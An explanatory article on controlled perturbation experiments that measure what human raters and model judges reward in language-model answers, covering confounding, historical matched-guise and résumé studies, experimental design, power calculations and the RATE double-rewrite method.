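# Controlled perturbation experiments on what human raters respond to

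## What is a controlled perturbation experiment, and why run one on raters?

In a controlled perturbation experiment, a researcher changes one property of something, keeps the rest as constant as possible, and measures how people's judgments of it change. In research on large language models, these judgments come from raters, people who score or compare the models' answers, often for pay. A researcher might insert a factual error into an answer, or add a hedge to a confident sentence, then show raters both versions and measure how much the ratings change.

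Raters are worth studying this closely because developers use their judgments to train language models and to decide which model is better. If raters respond to something the developer never meant to reward, training can pass that tendency on to the model.

### From a rater's choice to a trained model

The basic data is the preference label, a record of which of two responses a rater judged better. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), a study of how raters read the responses they compare, gives an example in which a user asks for interesting flavourings to mix into beef patties. Response A says that humans have put mayonnaise, mustard and other condiments in beef patties, and includes an odd line about mayonnaise as a weapon. Response B suggests teriyaki marinade or a Cajun mix. Asked to pick the more helpful response, the rater chose A. The label records only that choice, so we can't tell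 from it whether the rater found the weapon line funny, thought Cajun seasoning was too obvious, or clicked the wrong button.

Raters sometimes score each response instead, say from 1 to 5. Either way, a single overall judgment hides any trade-offs the rater made, as Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo point out in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023).

Developers then use the labels to fit a reward model, which is a model that learns from preference labels to give any response a numerical score. The usual link between scores and choices is a formula called the Bradley–Terry model. If responses A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), the probability that a rater prefers A is

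1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If two responses have equal scores, each has a predicted 50% chance of being chosen, and a gap of about 0.85 gives the higher-scoring one a 70% chance. Fitting adjusts the reward model until its predictions match the recorded choices as closely as possible. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring kinds of answer more common. Reward models are also used to pick the best of several candidate answers and to evaluate other models (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025, *RATE*). The same formula can produce a leaderboard by fitting one score per model to comparisons between many models' answers.

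Three kinds of judge supply the comparisons. Crowd raters come through open online platforms; Hosking and colleagues hired theirs on one called Prolific and required native English and a perfect approval record. Expert raters have training or subject knowledge, and they cost more. For *JudgmentBench* (2026), Yang, Chen and colleagues collected 1,530 pairwise judgments and 1,539 scores against a checklist from practising lawyers, on 30 legal tasks, and they valued the lawyers' time at about $48,500. (The word "expert" stretches quite far in this literature. In Hosking and colleagues' study the "experts" were the three authors, who checked a subset of the answers carefully themselves.)

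The remaining kind of judge is a model judge, a language model prompted to score or compare responses in place of a person. Model judges are fast and cheap, but they aren't interchangeable with people. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), three human raters reviewed 3,973 pairs, each made up of a prompt and a fact about the user, and marked the fact as relevant to the prompt in about 20% of them. Model judges marked it as relevant in 40–60%.

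### Why existing labels cannot show what raters respond to

Many preference labels already exist, so a natural way to study raters is to look for what the winning answers have in common. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, did roughly this with PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023. In PRISM, up to four models answered the same opening prompt, and a crowd rater scored every answer from 1 to 100. Across 29,347 answers and 1,396 raters, ratings were associated with length, formatting and refusal language at least as strongly as with text-based measures of the qualities, such as factuality, that PRISM's opening survey had asked about.

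If long answers tend to get higher ratings, raters may like length, but the correlation has other possible explanations. Long answers may contain more of what the user asked for, or stronger models may write more. Refusals are often only a sentence or two long, and raters dislike them. Of the ten error types that Hosking and colleagues examined, refusal lowered overall scores the most. Many short, low-rated refusals would therefore produce a correlation between length and ratings even if raters didn't care about length.

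Suppose raters score 100 long answers, 80 of them accurate, and 100 short answers, 40 of them accurate. They give every accurate answer a 4 and every inaccurate answer a 2, and they ignore length. The long answers average 3.6 and the short ones 2.8. An analyst who knew only the lengths and ratings would find that long answers score 0.8 points higher, but would be wrong to conclude that padding an answer raises its score.

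This is confounding: the property of interest travels together with something else that affects the outcome. Reber and colleagues state it formally for reward models, and the same reasoning holds for people. Let W be 1 if a response has the property and 0 if it lacks it, and let R be its rating. The analyst above calculated

mean of R where W = 1, minus mean of R where W = 0

and those two means come from different answers. What the analyst wanted was the average treatment effect, the mean change in rating from switching W on in the *same* answer while everything else stays put. More data does not close the gap between the two. With ten million answers the analyst would have a very precise estimate of the wrong quantity.

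Adjusting statistically for the other properties helps, but only with those that somebody measured well. In the clinical comparisons of *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), winning answers were systematically longer than losing ones, while preference scores went down as safety-related quality went up. That makes it hard to argue that raters picked longer answers because they were safer, but the longer answers may have been clearer, friendlier, or better in some way that nobody scored. And if the better of two legal drafts is usually also the longer one, a lawyer who keeps choosing the longer draft may just be good at recognizing the better one.

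Sometimes even the direction of influence is unclear. Hosking and colleagues found a correlation of 0.68 between how assertive an answer seemed and how good it seemed. Assertive answers might be better, raters might mistake assertiveness for quality, or raters might see assertiveness in answers they already like.

Asking raters for their reasons may not reveal which features they responded to, because a rater can sincerely say "I chose it because it was helpful" without saying what made it seem helpful. PRISM's raters also scored their reasons for choosing a response, and Chen and colleagues found that these reasons tracked how the raters perceived the response (as helpful or factual, for example) more closely than they tracked its measurable features.

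### The same answer, twice

The remedy is to make the comparison that natural data rarely contains. Suppose a user asks why exercise is good for them. One version of the answer is prose:

> Regular exercise lowers blood pressure, improves sleep and strengthens bones. Aim for about 150 minutes of moderate activity a week.

The other version has the same content as a list:

Regular exercise lowers blood pressure, improves sleep, and strengthens bones. A good target is about 150 minutes of moderate activity a week.

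The prose version is the base response, the list is the perturbed response, and formatting is the target property, meaning the one feature the experimenter intends to change. A hundred raters see the two responses side by side, in random left–right order, and pick the one they think is better.

If 50 of the 100 raters pick the list, formatting probably made little difference to this group on average, though half of them could love lists and the other half hate them. If 70 pick the list, formatting looks like the cause, because accuracy and completeness are the same in both versions. If the raters flipped coins, 70 or more would pick the list less than once in 10,000 tries. With only ten raters, seven or more would pick it by chance about one time in six, so the number of raters matters. One answer about exercise is also weak evidence about answers in general, so real experiments use many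 base responses.

### Where the method comes from

Social scientists ran experiments like this long before language models existed. In 1960 the psychologist Wallace Lambert and three colleagues studied how students in Montreal judged English and French speakers. An ordinary comparison would have mixed up the effect of the language with the effects of the speaker and what was said. According to the procedure quoted in Soukup's *On matching speaker (dis)guises*, four bilingual men therefore each recorded the same passage of philosophical prose in both languages. Students heard these eight recordings plus two filler voices and believed they were hearing ten different men. The speaker and the message stayed fixed while the language varied. This became known as the matched-guise technique, and two years later Lambert and others applied it to dialects of a single language. *Evaluational Reactions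 to English, Canadian French and European French Voices* (Preston, 1963), which followed up the 1960 study, reports that both English and French Canadian listeners had rated the English versions more favourably. Preston also noted that a person's voice might change along with the language, so that a speaker really does "sound" less intelligent in French. He chose speakers who used both languages habitually, but had to assume that this solved the problem. Rewriting an answer to change its tone can also introduce unintended differences, called off-target changes.

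Lambert's team did not tell listeners that they were hearing the same speakers more than once. A side-by-side test of two nearly identical answers can't hide its manipulation, but that may matter less than it seems. When Soukup piloted a matched-guise study in Oman, one listener recognised his own aunt and still rated her as sounding much less educated in Baluchi than in Arabic. This is a single anecdote, but it shows that knowing about the manipulation need not erase the effect.

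Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *The Halo Effect*, applied the same logic to personality. People who rate someone as likable also tend to rate that person as good-looking, but this correlation doesn't show that liking affects the rating, since likable people might really be better looking on average. So 118 students watched a filmed interview with a Belgian psychology instructor, who acted warm in the version half of them saw and cold in the other. His accent and the interview questions stayed the same. On an 8-point scale of liking, the warm version averaged 5.48 and the cold version 3.18. Most students who saw the warm version found his appearance appealing, and most who saw the cold version found it irritating. To check whether he actually looked better when acting warm, perhaps because he smiled more, Nisbett and Wilson showed both films without sound to 34 other students, who rated his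 appearance almost identically. Students who had seen the cold version reported that his looks, mannerisms and accent had made them like him less, and denied that disliking him had affected how they rated those things. They had the causation backwards, which is a good reason not to rely on raters' own explanations. A similar halo effect seems to occur when people rate language model responses. When Hosking and colleagues slipped in responses written for a different prompt, raters correctly marked them as irrelevant but also marked them as less factual, even though the instructions told raters to judge facts independently of the request.

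The best-known example comes from economics. In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) tested whether employers discriminate by race. Survey data could not settle this, because employers see things about applicants that researchers do not, and those things could explain any gap in outcomes. Preference data has the same problem, because the rater reads the whole answer while the analyst has only a handful of measurements. Earlier studies had sent matched pairs of actors to interviews, but two people always differ in many ways, and the actors knew the purpose of the study. Bertrand and Mullainathan instead sent nearly 5,000 fictitious résumés to over 1,300 job ads in Boston and Chicago, randomly giving each a White-sounding or African-American-sounding name. Résumés with White-sounding names got about one callback for every 10 sent, compared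 with about one for every 15 with African-American-sounding names.

Since the names were randomly assigned, they must have caused the gap, but that doesn't show what the names conveyed. Before sending any résumés, the researchers asked people in Chicago what race each name suggested and dropped names such as Maurice and Jerome, which many people did not read as African-American. They also checked whether the names signalled social class instead of race, and found little relationship between callbacks and the typical education of mothers who chose each name.

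### What researchers change, and what a change means

Researchers have altered model responses by inserting factual errors and by changing the length, the formatting, the amount of jargon, the confidence of the wording, and how much an answer flatters or agrees with the user. For each property, it is easy to confuse whether ratings change with whether they should change.

An experiment can answer the first question. The second needs a view about what good ratings would look like, which differs by property. If someone inserts a serious error into an answer, ratings ought to fall, so finding no effect is worrying. If someone adds flattery, most developers would hope to find no effect. The exercise list falls in between. A 70% preference for it could mean that raters fall for tidy formatting, or that lists are easier to read and raters were right to reward them. That result might please a developer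 building a tool that people will glance at on their phones, but worry one building a tutor that teaches essay writing.

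## How is such an experiment designed and analysed?

Suppose a developer wants to test whether raters prefer lists, using a few hundred questions instead of a single one about exercise. Most of the decisions that make the result trustworthy come before the rating starts.

### Choosing the property and the prompts

The target property needs a definition narrow enough that two people following it would make the same edit. "The same sentences, broken into bullet points" is much less ambiguous than "better structured", which could mean bullet points, headings or a more sensible order of ideas.

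The prompts determine which answers the result applies to. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2025) used 40 questions from a public set of 80. They dropped maths and coding questions, which many raters can't check, and creative writing, where taste matters more. This makes the ratings cleaner, but the results don't show how people rate code.

Some properties can only be tested with certain prompts. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested five properties. For length, list formatting and jargon, they used 100 real questions from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare models' answers. An answer can only flatter someone's opinion if they have expressed one, so for flattery the researchers generated 100 opinionated questions, such as one suggesting that modern art is lazy. For vagueness, they used questions about research on language technology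 and rated the answers themselves, because crowd raters often lacked the knowledge. If the results for vagueness and length differ, the cause could be the property, the questions or the raters.

### Making the pairs

There are four main ways to make a pair, plus one that leaves the text alone and changes only a label attached to it.

| Method | What stays fixed | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Hand edit | Every word the editor leaves alone | Many hours of work, and the editor usually knows what the study is about |
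| Mechanical edit by a short program | Every word the rule doesn't touch | Odd-sounding text, and only crude properties |
| Generation under a hidden instruction | The prompt and the model | The facts, length and wording can all change |
| Rewriting by a language model | Most of the content, if the model obeys | Small unrequested changes that are hard to spot in bulk |
| Label change | The entire text | It only tests reactions to labels, and often involves deceiving raters |

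Hand edits give the most control, because someone who changes "150 minutes" to "15 minutes" knows exactly what is different. But at ten minutes a pair, 800 pairs would take more than three working weeks.

Mechanical edits are much faster. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) uses programs that cut off an answer's last sentences, shuffle its sentences, change its numbers by a random amount, delete names, or repeat sentences as padding. The same rules work in English, Hindi, Arabic and Swahili because they rely only on spaces, punctuation and digits. KC used the pairs to test a model judge and always counted the original as the right choice, so no one had to label the pairs. But these edits don't always make an answer worse. Shuffling five unrelated tips for better sleep may leave the answer just as good, and changing 150 minutes of exercise to 151 wouldn't mislead anyone.

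Giving the model an instruction that raters don't see produces more natural text. To vary assertiveness, Hosking and colleagues told the model to respond as if it were either unfamiliar with the topic or very knowledgeable. But the model writes each answer from scratch, so the two answers may also contain different facts. The instruction to sound unfamiliar also produced many more refusals. Wu and Aji used the same approach to get answers with errors. GPT-4 sometimes returned an answer without any, so they reviewed every answer and edited it by hand where necessary.

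To test length, Bharadwaj and colleagues told GPT-4o to make an answer longer and change nothing else, which is hard to do literally because the extra words have to contain something. They then had the model shorten the result, so that both answers in the pair were rewrites. The wording of these instructions determines what raters compare. For jargon, one instruction asked for technical terms and the other for words that a non-expert would easily understand, so raters compared technical language with deliberately simple language, which is a bigger contrast than technical language with ordinary language.

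Changing only a label avoids all of these problems. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) added notes to answers before showing them to model judges, for example a note that 92% of reviewers had found the answer helpful, but left the text of the answers unchanged. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) had 505 people read comments on news articles, and some of the comments contained logical fallacies. Four groups each saw a different label, which credited the comments to a human, an AI, a human with AI help or an AI with human help, and a fifth group saw no label. All the comments came from humans with AI help, so most of the labels were false, as the researchers explained afterwards.

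Even a label can change more than one thing at once. *The human-authorship halo* (2025) first used one label reading "AI-generated, written by GPT-4" and another naming the French author Queneau, so raters could have been responding to his fame rather than to human authorship. The researchers then repeated the experiment with the labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored" and found a similar pattern, so fame alone can't explain the result.

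### Checking that the change worked

A manipulation check tests whether the target property changed as intended. A separate group of raters usually does this, because asking the main group how assertive an answer sounds would tell them what the study is about. Hosking and colleagues had a third group rate each answer's assertiveness and complexity from 1 to 5. The ratings showed that the instructions had worked, although answers in simple language were also rated less assertive.

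Software can do the check if the property is countable. In *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026), two language models rewrote six posts under four different prompts. Word counts, punctuation and line breaks increased, while the rewritten posts stayed similar to the originals on an automatic measure. The researchers concluded that the form had changed and the content was largely intact, though I'd be more cautious.

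The second half of that conclusion has weaker support, because one of the two models also shifted the measured sentiment by 29%, and a similarity score can stay high even when a rewrite changes "may help" to "will help". The models also changed some posts much more than others. The shortest post, with two sentences, changed by about 68% on average across the measures, and the least affected post changed by 14%.

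A thorough check also tests whether the change affected anything it wasn't meant to. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), 240 people got AI advice personalised in style, context, both or neither, then rated both kinds of personalisation on 7-point scales. Personalising the style raised perceived style by 0.51 points, and personalising the context raised perceived context by 2.18. The context change had no effect on perceived style. The style change lowered perceived context by 0.35 points, which was not statistically significant but doesn't show that there was no effect.

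### Deciding who sees what

An experiment can have the same person rate both versions (a within-rater design) or have one group rate the base responses and another the perturbed ones (a between-rater design). In a within-rater design, a harsh rater is harsh on both versions, so the harshness cancels out when the researcher subtracts one rating from the other. If people differ in harshness about as much as one person's ratings vary from answer to answer, a between-rater design needs twice as many ratings to be equally precise.

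It can be worth showing each rater only one version when seeing one affects how people rate the other. A rater who has just caught an invented statistic will probably read the next answer more suspiciously. *How to Disclose?* (2026) reports four experiments on how crowdfunding projects disclose their use of AI, and the researchers let each person take part in only one to avoid this kind of contamination.

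Many experiments mix the two designs. In Nahar and colleagues' study, each participant saw only one authorship label but read both sound and fallacious comments. If the label had changed from comment to comment, participants could easily have guessed that the study was about labels. The researchers also prepared matching sets of articles, so that an article with a fallacious comment in one set had a sound comment in the other, and nobody read the same article twice.

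Researchers also have to decide whether to show raters the two versions side by side or one at a time. Seeing them together makes small differences easier to detect, but it can also reveal the purpose of the study. If two answers match word for word and only one has bullet points, raters can easily guess that the study is about bullet points. Some will then pick whichever answer they think the researchers want. Others will apply a principle, such as "lists are easier to read", that they might never have thought of if they had seen one answer alone.

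Some evidence suggests that raters try to guess how the texts they see were altered. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026), people compared scientific texts with paraphrases by a language model. Most of them guessed which was which from cues such as sentence length and bullet lists, though they weren't very certain. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that a feature may stand out more in their edited pairs than in ordinary answers, where many things differ at once.

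Showing raters one response at a time instead of two side by side could push the result in either direction. Raters might like a flattering answer when they read it alone but find it annoying next to the same answer without the flattery. Showing one response at a time is closer to how people use chatbots, but it isn't obviously closer to rating work, because preference labels come from comparisons.

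One compromise is to compare each version with the same unrelated response. Some raters compare the prose answer with response C and others compare the list with C, so each rater sees an ordinary-looking comparison. Researchers then check whether the list beats C more often than the prose does. They can also mix in unrelated pairs as filler and ask raters at the end what they thought the study was about.

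### Order, questions and attention checks

Raters may favour whichever response is on the left. Suppose the list wins 70% of the time on the left and 54% of the time on the right. The average, 62%, is a fair estimate of how much raters like the list. A researcher who always put it on the left would report 70%. KC measures this position bias as

win rate when shown first − win rate when shown second

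which is 16 points here. Randomising the order balances it out on average. Wu and Aji went further and showed every pair in both orders, which doubled their total to 5,280 comparisons. Guessing the direction of the bias in advance is risky, since their expert raters leaned towards the second answer and their model judges towards the first. Stronger models aren't immune either. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), one of the stronger model judges changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the order was the only difference.

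The researcher then has to choose what to ask. "Which response is better?" matches how developers collect preference labels, but it doesn't show whether a rater missed an error or saw it and didn't mind. Separate questions can show this, and Wu and Aji tried asking about accuracy, helpfulness and language instead of asking for one overall verdict. But asking about accuracy reminds raters to think about it. When Hosking and colleagues had raters check for specific errors before giving an overall score, the errors and the scores were more strongly correlated than when other raters gave only the overall score. Researchers can avoid this by giving each type of question to a separate group, or by asking the overall question first and not letting raters go back.

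A choice between two responses shows which one a rater prefers but not by how much. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) collected both choices and ratings for the same responses as text and as audio. On average, raters scored the response they chose about 42 points above the other in text but only 28 points above it in audio, so a win reflected a smaller difference in audio. Ratings capture size, but they leave little room to detect an improvement if the base responses already average 4.8 out of 5. To address this, Xu and colleagues told their model judges that only exceptional answers deserve 7 or more out of 10.

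Attention checks catch raters who click without reading. The mismatched responses in Hosking and colleagues' study served this purpose, and raters scored them lower than the genuine response over 97% of the time. Nahar and colleagues inserted two check questions and ended the survey for anyone who failed. Wu and Aji made raters wait 20 seconds before submitting, which prevents instant clicking but doesn't ensure that they read.

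An attention check shouldn't overlap with what the study measures. In an experiment on whether raters notice errors, a researcher who excludes everyone who missed an obvious error has partly decided the result in advance. Exclusions can also unbalance the groups. In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, 7 of 53 audio raters and 5 of 53 text raters failed the check. That gap is small, but if audio tasks lost many more careless people than text tasks, the remaining audio raters would be more careful on average, making the comparison unfair. It is sensible to run the analysis with and without the excluded people, as *How to Disclose?* did after excluding 52.

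### Turning judgments into numbers

The mean rating difference is the most direct estimate of the average treatment effect. If pair i gets the rating R_i(1) for the perturbed response and R_i(0) for the base response, then over N pairs it is

(1/N) × sum of [R_i(1) − R_i(0)]

If raters choose between the two versions instead, the researcher can calculate the skew rate:

number of pairs in which the perturbed response wins / N

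The mean difference and the skew rate can lead to different conclusions. Suppose a more confident wording gains 1 point in 80 of 100 pairs and loses 4 points in the other 20, because it makes some wrong answers sound absurd. The mean difference is (80 − 80)/100 = 0, but the skew rate is 80%.

Under Bharadwaj and colleagues' definition of the skew rate, a tie counts as zero, so a rate a little below 50% doesn't necessarily mean that people prefer the base response. If 40 raters pick the list, 40 pick the prose and 20 call it a tie, the skew rate is 40%, although the raters are evenly split. Leaving out the ties, or counting each as half a win, gives 50%. Bharadwaj and colleagues also calculate a miscalibration rate, the share of pairs on which a model's preference differs from that of the human majority.

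The flip rate suits experiments that compare each version with a third response:

number of comparisons whose winner changes when the perturbed response replaces the base / N

The flip rate, the share of verdicts that change after a perturbation, is easy to misread because people are inconsistent. If 20% of verdicts change when raters repeat the original comparison, a flip rate of 25% is only five percentage points above that baseline. The flip rate also leaves out the direction of the changes, so researchers should report how many verdicts flipped each way.

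### Varying two properties at once

A factorial design varies two or more properties in combination. Wu and Aji used six kinds of answer, from correct to badly wrong or ungrammatical, each at about 100 and about 50 words, which made 12 versions per question.

The benefit is that a researcher can see whether one property changes the effect of another. Suppose raters give these average scores:

| | Correct | With an error |
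|---|---|---|
| Short | 3.8 | 2.8 |
| Long | 4.2 | 3.9 |

The error lowers the rating by 1.0 points in a short answer and by 0.3 in a long one. The interaction is the difference between these two effects, 0.7 points. It would suggest that raters are less likely to notice errors in longer answers, which an experiment with only short answers could not show. With the same number of ratings in each cell, the estimated interaction has twice the standard error of the error's estimated average effect, so detecting an interaction as large as that average effect takes about four times as many ratings.

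Factorial designs can also separate two causes that normally occur together. *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026) varied the true author of a piece of advice independently of the author named on its label, and found that people preferred the AI's text but also preferred advice labelled as human-written. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) applied a similar design to model judges. The researchers had matched the texts for quality, so the effect of the true author should have been close to zero, and measuring it let them test the matching.

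### Why a thousand ratings may not count as a thousand

If one rater who loves lists judges 1,000 pairs, the researcher learns a great deal about that rater and almost nothing about anyone else. Similarly, if 1,000 people all judge a single pair, the results reveal almost nothing about other prompts.

A standard formula shows how much this matters. If each person gives m ratings, and any two ratings by the same person have a correlation of ρ, the effective number of independent ratings is

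total ratings / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Twenty raters who judge 50 pairs each produce 1,000 judgments. If judgments by the same rater have a correlation of only 0.1, these provide about as much information as 170 independent judgments. This is one reason to limit how many judgments each person makes. Bharadwaj and colleagues allowed three per rater, Wu and Aji allowed 20, and Hosking and colleagues allowed 200.

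A mixed-effects model handles the problem in the analysis. In its simplest form it treats each rating as

overall average + effect of the property + this rater's offset + this prompt's offset + noise

The offsets account for some raters being more generous and some prompts getting better answers. Nahar and colleagues included offsets for the participant, the item and the set of articles. Raters may also differ in how much they like lists, which offsets don't capture. The model can then give each rater their own list effect. Without it, the interval around the average effect may be too narrow.

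A simpler option is to reduce the data to one number per independent unit. *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) tests whether model judges score identical documents differently under different names. It treats each of its 30 documents as one unit, so the sample size is 30 no matter how many scores the judges produce. Bharadwaj and colleagues collected three judgments per pair and took the majority. This leaves 100 data points per property instead of 300, and a 2–1 vote counts the same as a unanimous one.

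### How many pairs are enough?

Suppose 200 raters each judge a different pair, and 124 of them, or 62%, prefer the list. The standard error, which measures how much that percentage would vary from one sample to another, is

√(0.62 × 0.38 / 200) ≈ 0.034

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, so it runs from roughly 55% to 69%. Raters probably prefer the list, since 50% is outside the interval, but the preference could be slight or stronger than two to one.

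Now suppose the developer wants to detect a true preference of 55%. If raters had no preference, the observed share would vary around 50% with a standard error of 0.5/√N. The usual test declares a preference when the share is more than 1.96 standard errors from 50%. The developer also wants an 80% chance of passing that threshold if the true share is 55%, which statisticians call 80% power. For that, 55% has to be another 0.84 standard errors beyond the threshold, because 80% of a normal distribution lies above the point 0.84 standard errors below its centre. So the gap of 0.05 has to equal 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors:

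0.05 = 2.8 × 0.5/√N

This gives √N = 28, so the developer needs about 780 pairs.

With 100 pairs, the same calculation gives 2.8 × 0.5/10 = 0.14. The experiment can reliably detect only preferences of about 64% or more (or 36% or less), and it would miss a true preference of 55% about five times in six. Bharadwaj and colleagues collected human ratings on 100 pairs per property, so their data can reveal only strong preferences. Wu and Aji had even fewer expert ratings per version. Their experts judged 200 of the 5,280 comparisons, and each of the 12 versions appeared in at least 28 of those 200. Wu and Aji defended this number by citing the US Chess Federation's view that 25 games are enough to assess a player, but 28 comparisons can reliably detect only win rates about 25 points away from 50%.

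### When the result is "not significant"

A non-significant result means that the data are compatible with no effect, but they may also be compatible with a large one. If 55 of 100 raters prefer the list, the 95% interval runs from about 45% to 65%, so the developer can't rule out either indifference or a preference of nearly two to one. In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, the interval for the style change's effect on perceived context ran from −0.74 to 0.03, which includes zero but also side effects larger than the 0.51-point change in style itself.

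To show that an effect is small, a researcher needs an equivalence test. The researcher first states a margin, say 5 points either side of 50%, and then tests whether the true share is above 45% and whether it is below 55%. If both tests succeed, the preference is smaller than the margin. In practice, the researcher checks whether a 90% interval lies entirely between 45% and 55%. With 1,000 pairs and 51% choosing the list, the interval runs from about 48% to 54%, so the result passes. With 100 pairs and the same 51%, it runs from about 43% to 59%, so the result fails. An 80% chance of passing when raters truly have no preference requires about 860 pairs.

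Xu and colleagues used this kind of test to check their rewritten answers. Six computer science students compared 500 rewrites with the originals on a 5-point scale where 3 meant equivalent, and the researchers set a margin of 0.30 points in advance. An average of 2.9 would pass with an interval from 2.8 to 3.0, but not with an interval from 2.5 to 3.3.

Researchers have to set the margin before they see the data, or they could pick one that fits the result. The margin also has to reflect how the ratings will be used. A 2-point preference for lists hardly matters when one model beats another 70% of the time, but it could decide the ranking of two models at 51% and 49%.

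## Can one property of a response be changed without changing others?

All of these calculations assume that the two answers in a pair differ only in the target property. A small hand edit can come very close to meeting this assumption, but most other edits can't. When a researcher tells a model to hedge an answer, the model may drop the claims it can't state firmly, so the hedged answer is also shorter. A lengthened answer may contain new claims, and a rewriting model may fix typos regardless of its instructions. Hosking and colleagues' instruction to sound unfamiliar with a topic changed the rates of both genuine errors and refusals.

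If a rewrite changes several properties of a response, any of them could be the reason its ratings change. Reber and colleagues designed RATE, a method for reward models, to estimate the effect of one property even when the rewrites are imperfect.

### What the experimenter is trying to measure

Suppose the property is jargon. The average treatment effect compares two potential versions of the same answer, Y(1) with jargon and Y(0) without it. Any real answer exists in only one of these versions, so someone has to create the other, and the accuracy of the estimate depends on the quality of that second version.

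The average can also hide a difference between two groups of answers. The average treatment effect on the treated is how much a property changes the scores of answers that already have it. The average treatment effect on the untreated is how much adding the property would change the scores of answers that lack it. Suppose 30% of a model's answers use lists and score 0.5 points higher because of them, while the other 70% would score 0.1 points lower if they were rewritten as lists. The overall average is 0.3 × 0.5 − 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.08. A developer who saw only that number might conclude that lists barely matter and remove them all, which would lower the first group's scores by 0.5 points. Reber and colleagues see no reason to expect the two effects to match, so a researcher has to decide which one the question is about.

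### Why one rewrite is not enough

The naive estimator compares answers that happen to contain jargon with other answers that don't, so it is confounded in the same way as the earlier comparison of long and short answers.

The single-rewrite estimator is an improvement because it compares two versions of the same answer. A language model rewrites each answer to add or remove the jargon, and the researcher subtracts the score of the version without jargon from the score of the version with it. But one version is the original and the other is a rewrite, so the difference in scores also includes the effects of anything else the rewriting changed.

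Suppose jargon is worth 0.2 points, and the general polish that comes with rewriting (corrected typos, smoother sentences) is worth 0.5.

| | Answer that started without jargon | Answer that started with jargon |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| After one rewrite | 3.7 (jargon added) | 3.5 (jargon removed) |
| After two rewrites | 3.5 (jargon removed again) | 3.7 (jargon restored) |
| Single-rewrite estimate | 3.7 − 3.0 = 0.7 | 3.2 − 3.5 = −0.3 |
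| Double-rewrite estimate | 3.7 − 3.5 = 0.2 | 3.7 − 3.5 = 0.2 |

A single rewrite makes jargon look very valuable in one column and harmful in the other. If the two kinds of answer are equally common, the errors cancel and the average happens to be correct, at 0.2. If 80% of the answers started without jargon, the average is 0.8 × 0.7 − 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.5, which is too high.

RATE has the model rewrite its own rewrite to switch the property back, then compares the scores of the two rewrites instead of using the original's score. The model has polished both texts, so subtracting one score from the other removes the effect of the polish.

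This only works if the second rewrite doesn't add more polish. A typo can only be fixed once, but a model might make the prose a little more formal with each rewrite. If the second rewrite added another 0.5 points, the double-rewrite estimates would be −0.3 and 0.7, the single-rewrite errors with the columns swapped.

### The two assumptions, and how they fail

Reber and colleagues prove that the method's estimates are correct on average under two main assumptions. The first is that the off-target changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, so the model is as likely to fix typos when it adds jargon as when it removes it. The second is that the effects of these changes are additive, meaning they change the score by the same amount whether or not the response has the property.

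The proof is short. Let a(1) and a(0) be the parts of the score that depend on the property and on everything that rewriting leaves alone, such as the topic. Let p be the average contribution of whatever rewriting does change. The expected difference between the two rewritten versions is

[a(1) + p] − [a(0) + p] = a(1) − a(0)

The direction assumption can fail for length. Suppose raters give 0.2 points for length itself, and lengthening also adds a useful example worth 0.3 points, which shortening then removes. Only the long version has the example, so double rewriting gives 0.5 whether the answer started short or long. The two estimates agree but are both wrong, so agreement between the two directions doesn't prove that the method worked.

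Something similar seems to have happened in a few of the random samples that Reber and colleagues published. In one, the rewriting model, GPT-4o, had to make a positive answer about criminal justice degrees negative. It changed what a degree "is able to" provide to what it is "unable to" provide, which made the answer false as well as negative. The score fell from 0.107 to 0.039, then rose to 0.109 when the second rewrite made the answer positive again. Double rewriting attributes the whole gap of 0.070 between the two rewrites to sentiment, though some of it may be a penalty for the false claim.

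The additivity assumption fails if polish matters more for some answers than for others. Suppose jargon adds 0.2 points to an answer full of typos, because the writer still looks careless, but 0.6 points to a polished answer, because the writer looks like an expert. Double rewriting gives 0.6, which is a real effect of jargon in polished text, but the original answers weren't polished.

A property can also make no sense for some answers. When GPT-4o had to change the sentiment of a neutral question about folding clothes, its second rewrite described clothes as "annoyingly the same size". Reber and colleagues read the rewrites to look for such cases and used only datasets where the property made sense throughout.

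### How well the method did in its own tests

To test an estimator, a researcher needs to know the right answer beforehand. Reber and colleagues therefore asked how much a reward model's score depends on whether a film review starts with a vowel, which should be hardly at all. They then added typos to the reviews that started with a vowel and left the others unchanged.

One review in this test, which began "It wsa great to see", scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with "Great" and also fixed the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. When GPT-4o changed the opening back to "It was great", the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite (a single-rewrite estimate) suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points, but comparing the two rewrites (a double-rewrite estimate) suggests that it has no effect. Across the dataset, the naive and single-rewrite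 estimates moved further from zero as the share of misspelled words increased, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero.

Another test used a sentiment classifier in place of a reward model, since its output should depend on how positive a review is, not on its length. They resampled about 9,000 film reviews so that the share of long reviews that were positive rose from half to all. The naive estimate of the effect of length changed a lot as this share rose. The estimates from both rewriting methods stayed near zero, but the single-rewrite estimate became slightly more negative as length and positivity became more correlated. A third test, on 5,148 answers that people had rated for helpfulness and complexity, gave similar results. Double rewriting produced the most stable estimate, though single rewriting was close.

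These tests are good evidence that double rewriting removes a bias of the kind it was designed to remove. But the typo test is a favourable case, because GPT-4o fixes typos in nearly every rewrite regardless of direction, as the direction assumption requires. It provides little evidence about lengthening, where additions and deletions differ in kind.

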